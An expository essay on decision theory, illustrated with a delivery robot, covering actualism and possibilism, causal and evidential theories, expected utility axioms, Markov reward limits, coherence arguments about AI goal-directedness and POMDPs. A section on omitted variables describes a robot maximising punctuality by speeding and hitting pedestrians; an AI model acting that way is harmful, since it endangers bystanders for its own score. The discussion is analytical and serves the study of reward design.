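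An obvious objection to possibilism is that following its advice here leads to the worst outcome. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has two obligations. He ought to agree and write the comments, but *given* that he won't write them, he ought to decline. Christopher Woodard objects that possibilism looks even less plausible when only the agent's own interests are at stake. If Smith is afraid of flying and would never board the plane, it seems foolish of her to buy a ticket, even though she could board. Michael Zimmerman replies that boarding is just as much under her control whether the reasons for it are moral or selfish, which answers the charge of inconsistency but doesn't change the fact that she would be buying a ticket she won't use.

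Actualism's own problem is that, by the simple definition, Procrastinate ought to do two things he can't do together. He ought to decline, but he also ought to agree and then comment, because that would turn out better than declining. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't comment if he agreed. If he did agree and comment, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have done everything he ought to do.

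Most actualists avoid the conflict by being stricter about what counts as an option. On their view, a later act is available to the agent now only if the agent would perform it if it now wanted to. If the robot can commit itself, say by setting a lock that will keep it in the depot until it has charged or the bridge closes, then "wait, then charge if the bridge is open" is a single option worth 0.648. If its later software will ignore whatever it decides now, that plan is not an option. Jackson and Pargetter, in a passage that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes, treat choosing the set of options as separate from evaluating them, and think the right set depends on which question one is asking.

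### A designer who can't vouch for the agent

A designer choosing a robot's first step is in much the same position as a friend advising Procrastinate. Possibilists can agree that the friend should tell him to decline, because that is the best the *friend* can do. Fred Feldman makes the point with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. Similarly, the designer has to predict the robot's later behaviour, so under both possibilism and actualism, a designer who can't change that behaviour should take it into account.

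The prediction need not be all or nothing. With the charger busy for the next hour, let $c$ be the probability that the robot will charge after waiting if the bridge is still open. Waiting is then worth $0.52 + 0.128c$, which beats leaving at once only if $c$ is above 0.625. A designer with no good estimate of $c$ has a reason to prefer leaving, since its 0.60 doesn't depend on what the robot decides later. (*Probabilism*, a paper that treats the future as open, proposes a third view and argues that it reconciles the conflicting intuitions of actualists and possibilists.)

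The possibilist figure is still useful to a designer who can change the software. The difference between 0.648 and 0.52 shows that making a waiting robot charge reliably would add 0.128 to its chance of success. A designer who looked only at the actualist figure would send the robot out at once, and might never find out that it fails to charge. But the possibilist figure is dangerous as a test of whether the robot is ready to use, because charging would score 0.90 even if the robot then stayed in the depot forever.

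Agents can also go wrong when they rely on predictions about themselves. White imagines someone choosing between two incompatible ends, each of which takes three steps. If she has settled on the worse end, she can expect to finish its three steps but not the other three. The first step towards the worse end then looks useful and the first step towards the better one looks pointless, only because of what she has already decided. A planner can avoid this by comparing whole policies and using predictions only for later behaviour that its present decision can't change.

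### Causing success and being a sign of it

So far, we have learned nothing about the robot itself from its choice. Suppose instead that half the fleet has a hidden motor fault. On a low battery, a faulty robot crosses the bridge successfully with probability 0.3 and a sound one with probability 0.9, which averages to the usual 0.6. The fault also makes robots more likely to turn on their headlights before leaving, so 80% of the faulty robots do this, compared with 20% of the sound ones. The headlights have no effect on the trip.

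The company's records will show 42% success with headlights on and 78% with them off. Turning them on is a sign of failure but doesn't cause it.

*Evidential decision theory* rates an option by how likely success is given the news that the agent has chosen it. *Causal decision theory* rates an option by what choosing it would bring about. Let $k$ stand for the facts that the choice can't affect, which here means whether the motor is faulty. The two theories then calculate the chance of success like this:

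$$\text{Evidential: } \sum_k P(k \mid a)\, P(\text{success} \mid a,k) \qquad \text{Causal: } \sum_k P(k)\, P(\text{success} \mid a,k)$$

The evidential and causal formulas can disagree only when the choice is evidence about $k$, so that $P(k \mid a)$ differs from $P(k)$. A robot using the evidential formula on the fleet's records would leave its headlights off, even if they made the trip very slightly safer. A robot using the causal formula would be indifferent if the headlights had no effect, and would turn them on if they helped at all.

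Defenders of evidential decision theory have a good reply in cases like this. If the fault works by giving the robot an urge to turn on its headlights, and the robot can detect that urge, it already has evidence of the fault. Among robots with the same urge, turning the lights on is no further evidence of a fault, so both theories give the same answer.

This reply is much harder to make in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and a transparent one contains $1,000. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. The evidential calculation gives an expected $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The causal theorist answers that the million is already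 in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. The evidential theorist points out that most people who take one box get $1,000,000. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

An option has instrumental value only if it helps bring about the goal, so "conducive" is meant causally. The transition model $p(s' \mid s,a)$ should give the probability of arriving in $s'$ if the agent *were to* take $a$. A model fitted to the company's records would misestimate the effect of turning on the headlights, because the motor fault influences both whether a robot turns them on and what happens to it next. The company could fix this by deciding at random which robots turn on their lights, or by including the motor fault in the state.

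### Judging options by past experience

An agent may have no transition model, only a memory of what has worked. Van Berkel and colleagues developed a logic for such agents that represents the past as a single line of moments and the future as branching. An action is an *instrument* for a purpose if it has achieved that purpose for the agent at least once and the agent expects it to do so again in the immediate future. It is an *excellent* instrument if it has also never failed.

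Instruments for the same purpose are then ranked by their success ratio, which is the number of achievements divided by the total number of achievements and failures. A success counts as an achievement only if the action guaranteed the result, meaning that the result would have followed in every possible next moment in which the agent performed the action. An unsuccessful action counts as a failure only if the agent expected it to work.

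The ratio can mislead when the agent has little experience. For example, an action that worked on its only trial has a higher ratio than one that worked 999 times out of 1,000. The paper therefore requires a minimum number of trials. In its worked example, one action succeeded in both trials that counted, and another succeeded twice and failed once, for a ratio of 2/3. The first action is better if the minimum is two trials, but a minimum of three excludes it and makes the second the best available instrument. The second still isn't a good instrument if a good one must also have a ratio of at least 0.75.

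Old experience can be misleading too. Someone judging their skill at darts should perhaps count only the last 100 throws, because earlier ones may date from when they were still learning.

These definitions fit the delivery robot badly. If every uncharged trip across the bridge might fail, then success was never guaranteed, and the bridge doesn't qualify as an instrument no matter how many parcels arrive that way. A new robot has no instruments because it has no past. Van Berkel and colleagues leave advice and theoretical knowledge to future work. The logic also leaves out sequences of actions, so charging can't directly count as an instrument for a delivery that happens a step later. But the purpose can be a state in which some further action would succeed, and charging might qualify as an instrument for that.

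The success ratio also lacks a baseline. Suppose a night watchman opens the depot gate every evening at six, and a robot always beeps just before. If the robot expects this to continue, beeping is, by this measure, an excellent instrument for getting the gate open. Van Berkel and colleagues mention an optional condition that the result must be able to fail. This would rule out beeping if the gate were certain to open. But if the watchman might fall ill, the gate could stay shut, so beeping would meet the condition on any evening when the robot expected him to come. Comparing evenings with and without a beep would show that beeping contributes nothing.

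## Ranking options with a utility function over world states

The comparisons so far have counted only whether the parcel arrives on time. By that measure, a robot sitting at the depot with an undelivered parcel does as badly as one stranded halfway along the road. Its owner would probably prefer the first outcome, because somebody has to fetch the stranded robot. A utility function with more values than 0 and 1 can represent this preference.

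### From chances of success to expected utility

Until now, the robot's goal has been a set of world states, $G$, namely those in which the customer has the parcel at the deadline. The utility $u(w)$ of a final state $w$ has been 1 inside $G$ and 0 outside it. The *expected utility* of an option $a$ is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(a) = \sum_w p(w \mid a)\, u(w)$$

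Here $p(w \mid a)$ is the probability that the world ends up in $w$ if the agent takes $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. When states in $G$ have utility 1 and all others have utility 0, the sum is the total probability of the states in $G$. An agent that maximises expected utility with this function therefore maximises its chance of success, and the robot's 0.90 for charging is an example of such an expected utility.

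Now let delivery be worth 1, being stranded 0, and staying safe but undelivered $s$, which lies somewhere between them. Never leaving the depot used to be worthless, but it is now worth $s$. Backward induction works as before, with this extra option at every step:

| | $s = 0.3$ | $s = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave by the bridge now | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Never leave | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Charge, then choose well | 0.90 | 0.92 |
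| Best choice if the bridge closes during charging | take the road (0.70 against 0.30) | stay (0.80 against 0.70) |
| Chance of delivery under the best policy | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Chance of stranding under the best policy | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Leaving by the bridge now ranks above never leaving when $s$ is 0.3 and below it when $s$ is 0.8. Charging first is better than either in both cases, but if the bridge closes in the meantime, the two robots choose differently. The cautious robot plans as well as the other one, but its different utility function leads it to deliver fewer parcels. Someone who looked only at its delivery record might think it was a worse planner.

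The company doesn't need to know $s$ exactly, because any value between 0.70 and 0.95 leads to the same policy. A charged robot facing a closed bridge should take the road if $s$ is below 0.70 and stay if it is above. If $s$ is above 0.95, the robot should never leave, because even a charged trip across the bridge succeeds only 95% of the time.

### Why the order of outcomes is not enough

Both robots rank delivered above safe and safe above stranded. They still choose differently when the bridge closes, so a ranking alone doesn't determine what an agent should do under uncertainty. The choice also depends on how much worse safe is than delivered and how much better it is than stranded.

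Squaring the utilities shows this. Delivery stays at 1, stranding stays at 0, and a safe robot goes from 0.8 to 0.64. The order hasn't changed, but 0.64 is below the road's 0.70, so the robot now takes the road. By contrast, multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes which option is best, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which day was warmer on average.

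Suppose a delivery earns the company $10, a parcel left at the depot earns nothing, and recovering a stranded robot costs $40. Staying put is then 40/50 of the way from the worst outcome to the best, so $s$ is 0.8. The charged trip by road earns an average of 0.7 × $10 − 0.3 × $40 = −$5, which is why the robot should stay. (This assumes that the company cares about its average earnings, which is reasonable when each sum is small.)

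Without prices, the company could find $s$ by asking what chance of delivery, with the robot stranded otherwise, would be exactly as good as keeping the robot safe. If it would accept an 80% chance but nothing lower, $s$ is 0.8.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

Why average the utilities, though, rather than, say, look at the worst case? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in the 1940s. They started from preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and imposed four conditions:

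- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $B$ at least as much as $C$, then it likes $A$ at least as much as $C$.
- Independence: if it prefers $A$ to $B$, it also prefers a chance $p$ of $A$ (and otherwise $C$) to the same chance of $B$ (and otherwise $C$).
- Continuity: if it prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good to it as $B$.

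The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks the lotteries the same way. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. Continuity guarantees that the company's question about $s$ has an answer.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain independence with an example about fruit. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Tails gives chocolate in both cases, so only the fruit can affect the choice.

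Sensible-looking rules can break this condition. Suppose the company wants as many deliveries as possible, but insists that the chance of stranding stay at or below 5%. A charged robot faces a closed bridge with 2 hours left. The road would strand it 30% of the time, so staying is better under this rule. Now suppose the robot will face this choice only one time in ten, and will otherwise stay at the depot whatever it plans. Planning to take the road then gives a 3% chance of stranding, which is within the cap, and a 7% chance of delivery, so taking the road is now better. The preference has reversed even though the risk on each trip is the same. Bowling and colleagues show with a small example of their own that such constrained goals can also violate continuity.

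A defender of the independence axiom would tell the company to replace the cap with a penalty for each stranding. The company might answer that its insurer cares about the overall rate. Both positions make sense, and the theorem can't be used to settle the disagreement because it assumes the axiom.

The rule for Everest expeditions, which ranks them by probability of success and uses cost only to break ties, violates continuity instead, because no saving, however large, makes up for even a tiny drop in that probability. Without continuity, each option's utility is a list of numbers, and the agent compares these lists one entry at a time, in order.

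An agent can satisfy the theorem's axioms without doing any calculation, for instance by following a table that somebody else worked out. The theorem does not show that any real agent satisfies them, and it does not specify what the outcomes are.

### Final states, summed rewards and whole histories

Scoring the state of the world at the deadline works for a parcel that only has to arrive by then, but not for a medicine that the customer needs as soon as possible. For the medicine, the company could add up the score as time passes, subtracting a penalty $c$ for every hour the customer waits, up to the deadline.

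Delivery is still worth 1 and every other outcome 0, but each hour the customer waits now subtracts $c$. Counting a failed delivery as 3 hours, the customer waits an average of 1.8 hours if the robot leaves by the bridge now and 2.24 hours if it charges first. Leaving now is then worth $0.60 - 1.8c$ and charging first is worth $0.90 - 2.24c$, so leaving now is better when $c$ is above about 0.68.

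The summed rewards of reinforcement learning are scores of this kind, usually with a discount:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that depends only on the latest step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state) is a *Markov reward*. Scoring final states is the special case in which every reward before the last is zero and there is no discounting.

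The most general approach is to assign a number to the whole history, everything that happened from start to finish. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of walking to a park. All the routes are equivalent if you care only about getting there, but if you also want coffee on the way, you have to distinguish the routes that pass your favourite café from those that don't, even though they all end in the same place.

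Summed rewards also restrict an agent's attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second earns 5.5 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward chooses it. An agent whose utility is the square root of its total reward would choose the first, because √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. That agent still maximises expected utility. But Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward reproduces such a curved function of the total, because a reward for the latest step can't depend on how much the agent has already earned.

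### Tasks that no reward on states can express

Suppose the robot has an easy errand, with plenty of time and a reliable battery. The company wants it to inspect both routes, so it should take one to the customer and the other back. The state records where the robot is and whether it is on its way out or back. Which rewards would produce this behaviour?

No reward on these states can make the two acceptable policies, which use different routes out and back, better than the two unacceptable ones, which use the same route both ways. If going out by the bridge and back by the road is optimal, then the bridge is an optimal choice on the way out and the road is an optimal choice on the way back. If the reverse trip is equally good, the road is also optimal on the way out and the bridge on the way back. The robot could then use the bridge both ways and still earn the maximum reward.

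The errand is a version of a case in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). In the paper, a designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, entirely through rewards. Alice might specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions. For each of these, the paper proves that there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward can capture. Another of its examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

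Abel and colleagues tested how often these failures occur by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies optimal. The share of sets that had such a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. It was higher when those policies only had to beat all the others than when they also had to tie for first place. The environments were tiny and the tasks random, so these shares don't carry over to the tasks that designers actually set.

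The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that Alice can use if she knows the environment exactly. It either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. Exact knowledge matters because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A company that tuned its rewards at one depot could get different behaviour at the next.

Bowling and colleagues trace the errand's problem to a fifth axiom. Preferences must satisfy it, as well as the original four, for a Markov reward to represent them. Roughly, adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. On the errand, coming back by the road is better if the robot went out by the bridge, and coming back by the bridge is better if it went out by the road. Changing the first step reverses the preference, so no Markov reward can represent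 it.

How much this matters depends on what we need a reward to do. Skalse and Abate point out that any single policy that picks one definite action in each state is optimal under some reward, such as one that gives the robot 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes. They think that making the desired policy optimal is too weak a standard, because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the optimal policy. A useful reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

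By their stricter standard, a designer with several objectives can combine them into one reward only by taking a weighted sum. That excludes rules such as maximising whichever objective is doing worst. It also excludes the cap on stranding, except in degenerate cases. Skalse and Abate find similar limits for *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

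A reward can also have several components instead of being a single number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that such rewards can pick out any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra power comes from violating at least one of their axioms.

### Writing the history into the state

An easier fix for the errand is to include the robot's outbound route in the state. The company can then reward the robot for returning by the other route.

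The fix generalises. Suppose $u$ gives a utility to every history, and let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$. The company can pay the robot the change in utility at each step:

$$r_t = u(h_t) - u(h_{t-1})$$

Without discounting, these rewards sum to the utility of the full history minus that of the empty history, because the intermediate terms cancel. If the state contains the whole history so far, they are valid rewards on states. Utilities over histories and rewards on states are then equivalent in principle.

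A complete history is a very large state. A record of ten choices among four options can take over a million forms, not counting anything the robot observed. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory might not be able to compute a reward that depends on the complete history. But most goals need only a short summary of the past, such as one extra yes-or-no variable for the errand. Amir and colleagues go further and derive the states from the goal, treating experiences as the same state if the differences between them don't matter for the goal.

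Including more history in the state also doesn't reconcile the cap on stranding with expected utility. The cap limits the probability of stranding, but a single history shows only whether the robot was stranded, not whether the chance of stranding was 3% or 30%.

Defining utility over histories accommodates goals that depend on what happened, but Shah objects in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour then maximises some utility function. For example, suppose a robot spins on the spot until its battery dies. It perfectly maximises expected utility under a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it does exactly what it would in fact do, and 0 to every other. We therefore can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour from the claim that it maximises some utility function over histories. The single-policy reward has the same defect, since a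 reward of 1 for each prescribed action makes any prescribed policy optimal.

The claim rules out much more behavior when utility depends only on a few coarse features of the final state. Suppose all that matters is whether the robot ends up delivered, safe or stranded, with delivery worth 1 and stranding 0. Then no value of $s$ makes it right to set out across the bridge at once, because charging first is worth at least 0.90 and leaving at once is worth 0.60. If we saw a robot leave immediately, we could conclude that it had another goal, false beliefs or a faulty planner. Each detail we add to the final state weakens such conclusions. For instance, if the state includes the odometer reading, the robot might have left immediately because it wanted to keep that reading low.

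*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) replies to Shah that real agents have particular preferences and beliefs, and that coherence combined with these does constrain what they do. This seems right, since a robot that wants the parcel delivered and knows the probabilities can't coherently spin on the spot. But the constraint then depends on a premise about what the agent wants, which the mathematics doesn't supply.

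### Will capable agents maximise expected utility?

Some writers on AI risk have argued that sufficiently capable agents will end up maximising expected utility, whatever their goals. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an early presentation of the argument, opens by asking why an artificial intelligence should care which formalism is academically popular. Its proposed answer is that agents lose things they value when they depart from expected utility maximisation.

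The standard illustration is a *money pump*. Suppose a robot prefers charging bay A to bay B, B to C, and C to A, and will use 1% of its battery to move to a bay it prefers. Starting in A, it moves to C, then B, then back to A, ending with 3% less charge than it had at the start. Its strategy is *dominated*, meaning that another available strategy does better in some respect the robot cares about and worse in none.

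The argument then goes:

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents won't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents can be represented as maximising expected utility.

One reason to accept the second step is that training that grades agents by their results tends to remove a habit of giving up resources in a series of trades that ends with the option the agent started with.

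Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the first step. People often cite the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in support of it, but that theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does mention them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker offers bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. So the first step has to depend on money-pump arguments, which need assumptions that could be false.

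Gustafsson (2022) tries to defend each axiom with a separate money-pump argument. Thornley focuses on completeness because Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume it.

Preferences are incomplete when there is a gap between two options, meaning that a person prefers neither but is not indifferent between them. For example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. Thornley distinguishes a gap from indifference by adding a dollar to the egg. If the person were indifferent, they would now prefer the egg with the dollar, so if they still have no preference, they have a gap.

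The money pump for completeness uses three outcomes: the egg ($A$), the egg with a dollar less ($A^-$), and the album ($B$). The agent prefers $A$ to $A^-$ but has a preferential gap between $B$ and each of them. It can keep $A$ or give it up for a choice between $B$ and $A^-$. Giving up $A$ is consistent with its preferences, and so is choosing $A^-$ afterwards. If it does both, it ends up with $A^-$ when it could have kept $A$.

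The agent doesn't have to do both, however. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option when it prefers one it has already turned down. After giving up $A$, it would choose $B$. This policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness, and never requires it to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. If it doesn't know which trades are coming, a loss may just be due to its ignorance.

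The policy answers the common objection that a gap leaves the agent open to manipulation. A trader could otherwise move the agent in whichever direction completes the pump, but under the policy the agent refuses the last trade. However, the agent must remember what it has turned down, and its choice between $B$ and $A^-$ depends on whether $A$ was ever on offer. An expected utility maximiser needs no such memory. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* explains that such an agent ranks the situations it could move into in a fixed order, whatever it chose or passed up before. One could object that an agent that gives up $A$ and then insists on $B$ acts much as if it had decided that $B$ was better. But it might keep $A$ the next time, and it would still fail the test with the extra dollar.

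In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects three of the argument's claims, according to Harris's summary: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise it. Thornley's policy is a reason to doubt the second claim, and Shah's spinning robot is a reason to doubt the third. As for the first, an agent can have a weakness that nobody ever exploits. Training removes the losses that occur during training, and a money pump that requires an unusual sequence of offers may never come up.

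The strong conclusion therefore doesn't follow, but a weaker one is plausible. If developers train agents on tasks where outcomes determine the score, habits that waste time, money or battery charge will tend to disappear, and the agents will look more like maximisers of expected utility on such tasks. Experiments could test this prediction. It is also compatible with agents having incomplete preferences, since such agents need not waste anything.

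### Variables left out of the function

An agent that maximises expected utility perfectly can still do great harm if its utility function omits something people care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that an optimiser will often push the omitted variables to extreme values. It does so whenever that improves the score, because the function does not penalise it.

Suppose another delivery robot on a crowded pavement can travel $x$ km/h above walking pace, where $x$ is at most 10. Its chance of arriving on time is $0.90 + 0.009x$, and its chance of hitting somebody is $0.001x^2$. If the utility function counts only on-time delivery, the robot chooses the maximum speed, which gives it a 0.99 chance of arriving on time and a 0.10 chance of a collision.

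Now subtract 1 for each collision, so that hitting somebody is as bad as failing to deliver:

| Speed above walking pace | Punctuality only | Collisions included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 4.5 km/h | 0.941 | 0.920 |
| 10 km/h | 0.990 | 0.890 |

With collisions included, the best speed is 4.5 km/h. The robot chooses 10 km/h, which scores lower than not speeding at all. In Garcia's terms, the state has high utility but a low value on the "intention function", an idealised measure of what the designers wanted. The penalty for collisions should probably be far greater than 1, but the first robot would choose 10 km/h however much collisions mattered to everybody else.

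Even if each extra km/h added only 0.00001 to the chance of arriving on time, the robot would still choose the limit. It would have no reason to if speed didn't affect punctuality, or stopped affecting it above 3 km/h. An agent pushes an omitted variable to an extreme only when it can influence the variable and doing so helps with something the function includes.

The obvious remedy is to add the missing variable to the utility function, but designers have to think of it first and then decide how much it is worth. Abel and colleagues quote Michael Littman and others as saying that it is hard to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The state must also contain the variable. If the robot's states don't record whether it has hit anybody, no utility function over those states can penalise collisions.

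## Choosing when the world is uncertain and keeps changing

Until now, the delivery robot could always see whether the bridge was open. Suppose instead that it can't see the bridge from the charger, so it is uncertain about the present as well as the future. The robot saw that the bridge was open when it arrived, has charged for an hour, and has 2 hours left. There is a 0.2 probability that the bridge has closed since the robot arrived, and the robot fails if it tries to cross a closed bridge.

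### Belief states

An agent's *belief state* is the probability it assigns to each possible state of the world. The robot assigns 0.8 to the bridge being open and 0.2 to it being closed. On a full battery, heading for the bridge succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and taking the road succeeds with probability 0.70, so the robot should head for the bridge.

An agent that acts as if the likeliest state were true can choose badly. If the bridge were open with probability 0.6, "open" would still be the likelier state, but the bridge would be worth only 0.57 and the road 0.70, so the robot should take the road. The bridge is the better choice only if the probability that it is open is above 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, add that an agent needs to represent how unsure it is to see any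 point in reading a map or asking for directions.

Their subject is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which adds two things to an ordinary MDP. One is a set of observations the agent may receive. The other is an observation function $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ after taking option $a$ and arriving in state $s'$. After each step, the agent uses Bayes' rule to turn its old belief state $b$ into a new one, $b'$:

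$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} p(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum applies the transition model to the old probabilities, which is how the probability that the bridge is open fell from 1 to 0.8 while the robot charged. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a traffic service now reports that the bridge is closed, and its reports are right 90% of the time whether the bridge is open or closed. Multiplying each state's prior probability by the probability of this report gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for open and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for closed. The probability that the bridge is open is therefore 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. If the service had reported an open bridge, the probability would have risen to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.97.

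Failing to see something is also evidence. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent is in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and an agent that hits the end of the row stays put. At first, the agent is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and doesn't see the goal, so the probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. If the agent had been in square 2, the second move would probably have taken it to the goal, so not seeing the goal makes square 4, at the eastern end, much more likely.

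A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's past that is relevant to the current state of the world. It therefore has the Markov property, and the Bellman equation works with belief states in place of world states. One difficulty is that there are infinitely many belief states, even for a bridge that can only be open or closed. An agent that responded only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looked the same. Kaelbling and colleagues note that such an agent can do better by choosing partly at random, because otherwise it tends to get stuck in loops.

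Most actions both change the world and provide information, so a POMDP doesn't divide them into two types. Stopping to ask for directions makes a robot late, and a robot that drives into a wall learns where the wall is.

### What information is worth

The value of a piece of information is the average result of the agent's best choice after each possible answer, minus the result its best choice would give without the information.

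If the robot could look at the bridge before choosing, it would take the bridge when it is open and the road when it is closed. Its chance of success would be 0.90, the same as when it could always see the bridge, so a perfect look is worth 0.14. The traffic service reports the bridge open 74% of the time and closed 26% of the time. A robot that follows these reports succeeds with probability 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.26 × 0.70 = 0.866, so the report is worth 0.106.

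| What the robot learns before choosing | Chance of success | Chance if the road could never succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| A report that is right 55% of the time | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| A report that is right 90% of the time | 0.866 | 0.760 |
| The true state of the bridge | 0.900 | 0.760 |

Even perfect information can be worthless. In the last column, the road can never succeed, so the robot would try the bridge whatever it learned.

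The report that is right 55% of the time is worthless for a similar reason. After a report that the bridge is closed, the probability that it is open falls from 0.80 to about 0.77. That is still above 0.74, the threshold below which the robot would switch to the road, so it still chooses the bridge. A report is useful to this robot only if it is right more than about 59% of the time.

Most goals involve some choice that learning a new fact could change. This is why *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* includes information among the things writers have proposed as useful for nearly any goal.

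### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

Suppose an agent can choose an option now, or first learn which of several answers $e_1, e_2, \dots$ is true and then choose. The theorem is that

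$$\max_a \sum_k P(e_k)\, EU(a \mid e_k) \;\le\; \sum_k P(e_k)\, \max_a EU(a \mid e_k)$$

On the left, the agent picks one option and keeps it whatever the answer is. On the right, it picks the best option for each answer. It could still pick the same option every time, so the right-hand side can't be lower. The right-hand side is higher if there is some chance of an answer that makes a different option better.

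*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" when stated without its presuppositions, and it is easy to construct cases where they fail. One presupposition is that the information is free. If looking at the bridge took the robot an hour, it would have too little time left for the road, and the bridge would have another hour in which to close. The robot's chance of success would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.608, below the 0.76 it gets without looking.

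Getting the information also must not affect whether the options succeed. Suppose the robot had to phone the bridge keeper, and he closed the bridge for an inspection whenever anybody phoned. The robot would then know that the bridge was closed, and would be left with the road's 0.70.

Finally, the agent has to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. A robot that took the 55% report at face value would succeed with probability 0.747, slightly less than if it had never received the report. The same would happen to a robot that updated correctly but wrongly believed the service was right 90% of the time, even though it would expect to succeed with probability 0.866. The theorem compares expected utilities calculated from the agent's own probabilities, so an agent whose probabilities are wrong can still do worse after receiving information.

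Free information does not always help. The robot gains from the 90% report on average, but in 8% of cases the report leads it to take the road even though the bridge is open.

Good assumed that the agent becomes certain of whatever it learns. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse through fog that makes it more likely, but not certain, that a bridge is open. The agent then has to update by Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of Bayes' rule.

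### Waiting before an irreversible step

Sometimes an agent can't look now but will learn more later. Suppose the charged robot has 3 hours instead of 2, and a perfectly reliable report on the bridge will arrive in an hour. The robot can't turn back once it has left, so it must choose between leaving now and waiting for the report.

If the robot leaves now, its best chance is still 0.76. If it waits, the probability that the bridge will be open when the report arrives is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The robot can then choose between the bridge and the road, which gives 0.64 × 0.95 + 0.36 × 0.70 = 0.86. It should wait, even though waiting makes the bridge more likely to be closed.

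A planner that omitted the report would wrongly choose to leave now. Without the report, the robot's best choice after waiting an hour is the road, at 0.70, which is worse than leaving now. The report adds 0.16 to the value of waiting, but only a robot that hasn't already left can use it.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about building on wild land. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, but people can still build later on land they have left alone. If planners expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, comparing today's estimates of the costs and benefits makes building now look better than it is, even for planners who don't mind risk. Economists call the value this comparison leaves out *quasi-option value*.

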